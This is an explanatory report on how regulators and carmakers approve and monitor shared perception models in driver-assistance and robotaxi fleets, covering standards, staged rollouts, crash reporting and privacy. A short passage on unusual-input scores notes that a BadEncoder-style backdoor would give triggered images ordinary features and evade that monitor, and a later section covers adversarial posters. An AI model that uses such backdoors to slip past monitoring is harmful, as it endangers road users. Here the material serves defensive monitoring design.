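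In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day. It is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to such a car.

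A US carmaker can therefore release a new encoder without prior approval, although it must recall cars with a safety defect and report certain crashes. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, validation and safety monitoring after deployment among the guidance's possible chapters, with public comments open until 31 July 2027.

China is about to introduce mandatory standards, including one for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *China issues mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems*). This standard has separate requirements for systems that work in a single lane, in several lanes, or along a navigation route. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars have such assistance and that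 the standard covers data recording and the manufacturer's safety duties. Assessors will use track tests, road tests and document inspection (王, 2026, *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布*).

A second Chinese standard, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, follows on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the assessment includes the company's capabilities, its safety case and confirmatory tests. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*.

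| Rule | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | Vehicle type and company processes | In force |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | Vehicle type and company processes | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Vehicle type, for automated lane keeping | In force |
| UN Regulation 171 | Vehicle type, for Level 2 assistance | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vehicle type, for automated driving | Draft; objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
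| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Vehicle type, for full automation | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| US self-certification | Vehicles, certified by their maker | In force |
| China, GB 47955-2026 | Vehicles with any of three kinds of assistance | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, automated driving standard | Vehicles with Level 3 or 4 systems | From 1 July 2027 |

Most of these rules cover a single vehicle function or system, and none provides for approving a perception model by itself. This is reasonable because the same detector can be safe enough for emergency braking but far too weak for driverless driving. But several authorities may examine the same encoder, each for a different function, without any of them considering how often those functions fail together.

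### Proposals that would reach the shared part

GlobalAutoRegs summarises three papers for a UN meeting in October 2026 that would bring the rules closer to addressing shared models. The European Commission proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and that findings from cars in use lead to corrective action and a review of the approval.

The United Kingdom considered approving an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do for some vehicle parts. A supplier could then have its system assessed once instead of for every vehicle type. The paper warns that requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that a supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Carmakers could also treat a separately approved system as proven, even though a new camera position or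 a different braking system can invalidate the evidence behind that approval.

Japan asked how the rules should treat systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. It raised concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian output for engineers to test. They could then no longer gather evidence for each head and would have to rely on simulation and whole-vehicle tests instead.

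## How can a fleet be monitored for a failure that every car shares?

No validation catches every fault, and the first sign of a shared one may be a single odd event in one function of one car. If the event involves lane centring and the carmaker treats it only as a lane-centring problem, it may overlook that the same encoder also supplies emergency braking in two other car models. To find a shared failure early, a company has to know what software every car is running and collect signals that don't all depend on the faulty perception model. It should also decide in advance how many events justify halting an update.

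### A record of what every car runs

The table shows part of an invented record for one car. The codes identify particular files.

| Function | Camera | Encoder | Head | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Front, version B | E7 | H12 | Radar |
| Lane centring | Front, version B | E7 | H31 | Driver monitoring |
| Headlight dimming | Front, version B | E7 | H08 | – |
| Driver monitoring | Cabin, version A | C4, fine-tuned from the same base as E7 | H22 | Steering-wheel sensor |

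Suppose emergency braking fails to react to a tanker lorry with a mirror finish. The engineers look up E7, run the recording through lane centring and headlight dimming, and search for other models that use E7. Checking driver monitoring is less urgent because it shares only the pretrained base. If all the failures come from cars with version B of the front camera, the engineers also test the recordings against images from version A.

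A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, shows whether two cars have exactly the same weights. Changing a single weight changes the code, so a fine-tuned copy no longer matches its original. The record must therefore also state which file each model came from. The car should store these codes with every event, because it may install an update before anyone examines the event.

Some recalls already depend on version records. The robotaxi developer Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because software before version RC-01-05 might change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. A product version like this identifies which vehicles to recall, but it does not show whether another product contains the same encoder.

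In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the hardware version of every car, whether each car had two particular updates, and the FSD version and firmware at the time of each crash. It requested monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by software version, so it could calculate crash rates per version only roughly, by matching months to releases. Tesla also had to give the expected and actual reductions in the crash rate for each relevant change, which a company can do well only if it already records mileage by version.

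### What each signal misses

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Harm that has occurred | Errors that have not yet caused harm |
| Driver takeovers | Errors that an attentive driver notices | Errors that nobody notices; all errors in driverless cars |
| Hard braking | False detections and late reactions | Objects the car never detects |
| Disagreement between sensors | An obstacle that only one sensor detects | Conditions that disturb both sensors |
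| Unusual-input scores | Images unlike the training data | Ordinary-looking images that the model misreads |
| Shadow mode | Differences between a new version and the old one | Errors that both versions make |

Fatal crashes are too rare to help judge an update. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* puts Waymo's record at two deaths in 200 million miles by February 2026 and calls this somewhat better than human drivers' record. But with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, a range that includes the US average of 1.1.

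Frequent signals such as driver takeovers, hard braking and warnings can be misleading. Drivers take over when the system makes an error, but also when they want to leave the motorway. Some faults make the figures look better. A car brakes hard less often if its perception model stops detecting obstacles, and a driver-monitoring model issues fewer warnings if it stops detecting phones. A company should therefore investigate an unexpected fall in hard braking or warnings as well as a rise.

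An unusual-input score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. A simple version is

d² = Σ (f_i − m_i)² / s_i²

where f_i is a feature of the new image, and m_i and s_i are that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. With two features, training images score 2 on average. If both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an image with the features (3, 4) scores 25 and the car can upload it. But the features come from the encoder that the score is supposed to check. A backdoor like BadEncoder's, which gives an image with the trigger the features of an empty road, would produce a perfectly ordinary score.

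A monitor can detect some perception failures without knowing the correct label. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) re-examines the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it lost the history it needed to predict her path. Counting the label changes could have flagged this failure.

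Uber's test cars had driven that circuit about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so similar switching had probably happened before. But Uber had no safety management system, and according to press reports that Macrae cites, it did not always act quickly on safety concerns. Better signals would have helped only if someone had been assigned to read them and authorized to stop the tests.

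In shadow mode, a car runs a new model without using its output to drive. Engineers can compare that output with the old model's and with what the driver did. If drivers repeatedly brake hard where the new model detects an empty road, their braking provides a correction that depends on neither model. The amount of extra computation depends on what has changed. In the earlier example, where one encoder and four heads take 13 units of work per frame, testing one new head adds one unit, while testing a new encoder with four new heads doubles the work.

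### Indicators for claims in a safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for the safety of autonomous products, links such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to test whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not directly apply to Level 2 assistance.

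Suppose a safety case claims that the car fails to detect fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight. The indicator is the measured miss rate, and the threshold is one in 10,000. If the rate measured across the fleet is three in 10,000, the claim is probably false, and the company has to repair the model or change the argument. This is true even if every missed pedestrian was on the pavement and nobody was hurt, in which case crash statistics would show no problem.

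When an indicator for a shared encoder crosses its threshold in one product, the version record shows which other teams to tell.

### A monitor with the same blind spot

To measure how many pedestrians or cyclists a model misses, the company has to know how many were there. If it takes that number from the same model, it will always find that the model missed none.

Suppose 10,000 cyclists pass a group of cars. The camera model detects 9,000 of them and a separate lidar detects 8,000. If their misses are independent, both detect 7,200. The engineers do not know the true total, but ecologists have a formula for this problem, which they use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

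total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Here the estimated total is 9,000 × 8,000 / 7,200, or 10,000 cyclists. The engineers correctly conclude that the camera model missed 1,000 of them, including 200 that neither sensor detected.

If cyclists hidden behind parked cars are hard for both sensors to detect, both might detect the same 7,900. The estimated total is then 9,114, so the camera model appears to have missed 114 cyclists instead of 1,000. If the company replaces the lidar with a second copy of the camera model, all three counts are 9,000 and the estimated number of misses is zero. A larger labelling model trained on similar images would probably give a result between these extremes.

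Human reviewers can label clips independently of the model, but the company has to choose some of the clips at random, because an object that the software never noticed may not trigger an upload. Reviewers would have to watch about 15,000 random clips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs in one clip in 5,000, which would take 250 hours at a minute per clip. They should also see the clips without the boxes the model drew, because people tend to accept labels that are already there.

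A carmaker that sells cars without lidar could fit it to 100 of them to monitor for shared failures. At 40 km a day each, they would cover about 1.5 million km a year, enough to measure frequent errors but not one that occurs once every 10 million km.

### Ten days with one per cent of the fleet

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small share of its cars and watches them before it continues. Suppose it has a million cars and starts with 1 per cent. If each of these 10,000 cars drives 40 km a day, they cover 4 million km in ten days. With the old version, cars brake hard for no visible reason twice per million km. The company should expect 8 such events if the update changes nothing and 16 if it doubles the rate.

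Actual counts will vary by chance. If the events are independent and their expected number is μ, the probability of at least k events is

P(N ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^j / j!, with j running from 0 to k − 1

If a company halts the rollout at 14 events (k = 14), this gives about a 3 per cent chance of halting a harmless update (μ = 8) and about a 73 per cent chance of halting one that doubles the expected number of events (μ = 16). About 27 per cent of updates that cause such a doubling will go on to more cars.

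Waiting for 20 days with an alarm at 24 events raises the chance of catching a doubling to 94 per cent, while the false-alarm rate stays at about 4 per cent. The wait adds few events compared with a release to everyone, because in ten days a doubled rate causes 8 extra events among 10,000 cars and 800 among a million.

Rarer events take longer to count. The table shows how long it takes to reach 8 expected events, the number that gives the same error rates as the ten-day test.

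| Events with the old version | 10,000 cars | All million cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per million km | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| 2 per 10 million km | 100 days | 1 day |
| 2 per 100 million km | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| 2 per billion km | 27 years | 100 days |

Testing an update on a small group of cars would take too long to reveal its effect on the rarest events, so a company must either release the update without knowing or track something more frequent, such as near-collisions. Tracking near-collisions works only if the update changes their rate and the crash rate by similar proportions.

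Choosing the first 10,000 cars at random helps, because cars from one sunny region would not reveal faults that occur in snow. But a fault that depends on hardware can go unnoticed even in a random group. If 5 per cent of cars have an older camera, the group contains only about 500 of them. They cover 200,000 km in ten days, and a doubled rate raises their expected number of events from 0.4 to 0.8, which nobody would notice. The company can use the version record to include more of these cars in the first stage.

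The company can compare updated cars with cars still on the old version, in the same places and on the same days, so that a foggy week doesn't look like a bad update. But this comparison reveals only regressions. If both versions miss the same cyclists, the two groups have equal miss rates, so the company also needs fixed thresholds such as those in UL 4600.

A shared encoder requires many indicators, and each can raise a false alarm. If a company watches 20 unrelated indicators with a false-alarm rate of 3.4 per cent each, a harmless update has a 50 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Stricter thresholds reduce these alarms but also catch fewer real faults. The company could set strict thresholds for comfort features and accept more false alarms for emergency braking.

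### An attack at one junction

A deliberate attack may affect only the cars that pass one place. The same million cars drive 40 million km a day and brake hard needlessly about 80 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. If an adversarial poster causes five more of these events a day, the fleet's total stays well within its normal variation.

A map of the events would show the attack within a day. Suppose the company divides the roads into a million 100-metre stretches, each used by 400 cars a day. Each stretch should average about 0.0006 events a week. Across the whole map, chance alone would produce three events on the same stretch in the same week only about once in 30,000 weeks, but the poster would cause three on its first day.

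Real roads are less uniform, and a sharp bend or a steel bridge can cause repeated braking without any attack. Somebody has to look at the images to tell the difference, though it may matter less than it seems, since an accidental trigger endangers drivers too. The method would not help against a person who carries a trigger from place to place. To detect that, the company would have to search the images for similar objects instead of looking for repeated locations.

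### Taking a bad version off the road

The simplest response to a bad update is a rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version. The company has to restore the old shared encoder together with its matching heads. This also removes the new encoder's improvements to other functions and reopens any security hole the update had closed. A rollback doesn't fix a flaw that was already in the earlier version, or help when changes in roads and traffic have made both versions less accurate.

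Disabling a single function is more precise. Suppose emergency braking prevents 40 crashes a month across the fleet, and a new flaw makes it cause three by braking when there is no hazard. Turning it off would mean 37 more crashes a month. The same flaw in lane centring may justify turning lane centring off, since drivers can steer themselves. If driver monitoring fails, the company also has to switch off or restrict the assistance functions that rely on it.

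A company can also keep a function but limit it to certain conditions, such as daylight or lower speeds. US regulators are beginning to include such limits in approvals. When NHTSA allowed Zoox in July 2026 to deploy robotaxis that do not meet some federal standards, it attached a condition that lets the agency issue "Operational Authorizations". Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can update and expand these as the technology matures. It is not yet clear whether the agency would also use them to narrow the conditions quickly after a fault.

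Ordering every driverless car to stop at once can do more harm than the fault itself. Suppose an operator has 1,000 robotaxis on the road and discovers a flaw that causes one crash per 100,000 km. If each car finishes its trip and returns to a depot, driving 5 km on average, the expected number of crashes is 0.05. If all 1,000 stop where they are, they could block streets all over the city, as about a hundred did in Wuhan. But if the flaw causes one crash per 1,000 km, the same drives to the depot would lead to about five crashes. Before an emergency, an operator should work out these figures and plan which cars stop first.

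Stopped cars can obstruct emergency services. In a July 2026 letter to developers, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. The stop command could also itself cause a fleet-wide failure, since an intruder or a careless employee could use it to halt every car. Requiring two people to approve the command and limiting it to one district at a time would reduce that danger.

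### What US companies have to report

Regulators see only some of these signals. UN rules require manufacturers to monitor approved systems in use. In the US, the main source is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget to approve three more years of reporting. It decided to keep the order as amended in April 2025 for now and plans a separate rule to make it permanent.

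For Level 2 assistance, companies must report a crash if the system was active within the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due five days after the company learns of the crash. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and many minor crashes. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,400 on crashes with automated driving systems.

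The agency declined to require companies to report mileage or near-misses. It regards the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies, and argues that reporting more data would burden them further. It can also request mileage during an investigation, as it did from Tesla.

That answer works less well for a fault that several companies share. Suppose ten brands buy the same encoder, and it contributes to two similar crashes at each brand in a year. No brand would stand out, despite the total of 20 crashes. None of the report fields described in NHTSA's notice identifies a perception model or its supplier, so an investigator would have to notice the similarity in the crash descriptions.

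The public has even less information. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that companies can keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Outside researchers would need these fields most to find a shared fault. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, published in November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

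Companies can only report crashes they know about. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving assistance. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of the one in Philadelphia from the investigators after a month. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the NTSB found that the data didn't include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. NHTSA has responded that a company has notice of a crash if it hears of it from any source, but this doesn't help when the company hears nothing.

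In April, NTSB (2026) recommended that new cars with Level 2 assistance automatically notify their makers of reportable crashes. It also wants the cars to record driver alerts and faults in functions such as emergency braking, lane centring and driver monitoring. Recording all of these in one car would make it much easier to find failures that affect several functions at once. The NTSB had earlier asked NHTSA to collect data on mileage driven with automation on, and closed that request as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded".

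Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made the same point about mileage in a June letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Nobody can turn crash counts into rates without knowing how far the cars have driven. If one version has 20 crashes in 100 million km and another has 10 in 20 million km, the second has a crash rate two and a half times as high despite having fewer crashes.

The senators also criticised Tesla's own safety statistics, which count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash. If a driver takes over from a drifting car and hits a barrier eight seconds later, the crash counts under NHTSA's order but not in Tesla's figures. The senators added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Their letter is a political document that draws heavily on a Reuters investigation, but the senators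 were right that NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order.

The senators also want companies to report sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. Reporting every near-miss individually would probably give NHTSA more than it could read. Monthly totals of mileage and serious events for each software version would take less work and would show which versions to investigate.

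### Learning from another company's crash

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi did not detect her underneath it, tried to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later, Bauranov writes, a Waymo car hooked a metal barrier while turning, tried to pull over, and scraped five parked vehicles. Both cars kept moving after a contact that their software had not interpreted correctly. The two companies had separate software, so the similarity is not evidence of a shared model, but a test based on the first crash might have prevented the second.

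Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, proposes giving NHTSA powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Regulators would first agree on common categories for incidents. When one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA could order every operator to test for it and correct it by a deadline. The order would describe the behaviour and let each company decide how to fix it. He also wants independent public analysis of some serious incidents and a confidential way to report near-misses, like the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976.

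An order of this kind could lead to tests of a shared encoder even if none of the companies knew they shared it, because each would have to test its own cars. But Bauranov's proposal covers only autonomous vehicles. If a robotaxi and a Level 2 car used the same encoder, the order would not cover the Level 2 car, which may belong to a much larger fleet.

Companies have reasons to resist detailed reporting. A report can reveal how their software works, and details of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Companies might also record fewer near-misses if each one could lead to an order. Confidential reports to a neutral body would ease these worries, though the public would learn less. Bauranov is optimistic because there are few robotaxi operators and their cars keep detailed recordings. The US transport secretary asked Congress in July 2026 for national data-sharing initiatives,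 but shared data would help with common faults only if it identified the perception models involved.

### Video of the driver

Cabin video is often the best evidence of what the driver was doing. Macrae reports that in the Uber crash, it showed that the operator had looked away from the road for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Similar recordings from ordinary cars would help carmakers find errors in driver monitoring, but they would also show people arguing, crying or sleeping, and passengers who never agreed to be recorded.

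The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 severely limits such recordings. It requires the mandatory drowsiness and distraction warning systems to work as a closed loop, keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing and not share it with third parties. A carmaker therefore cannot simply collect video from these systems across Europe and search it for missed warnings.

Cars can send counts instead, and can even hide each driver's answer. Suppose the company wants to know how many drivers ignored a first warning this week. Each car tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. If p is the true share of drivers who ignored a warning, the share of cars that send yes is

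q = p/2 + 1/4

so the company can calculate p as 2q − 1/2 without knowing whether any particular answer is true. The price is precision. With 10,000 cars and a true share of 10 per cent, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if every car told the truth. An update that raised the share to 11 per cent would be hard to notice in the first stage of a rollout, but easy to notice among a million cars, where the standard error is 0.09 points.

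These counts come from the driver-monitoring model, so they leave out drivers it wrongly classified as attentive. To find those drivers, people have to watch the video. A carmaker could upload short, randomly chosen clips from volunteers or its own test drivers. Volunteers may drive more carefully than others because they know they are being recorded, and a few hundred people will not include every combination of face, glasses and light. Blurring faces is a common way to protect people in road images, but in cabin video it would hide the eyes that reviewers need to see.
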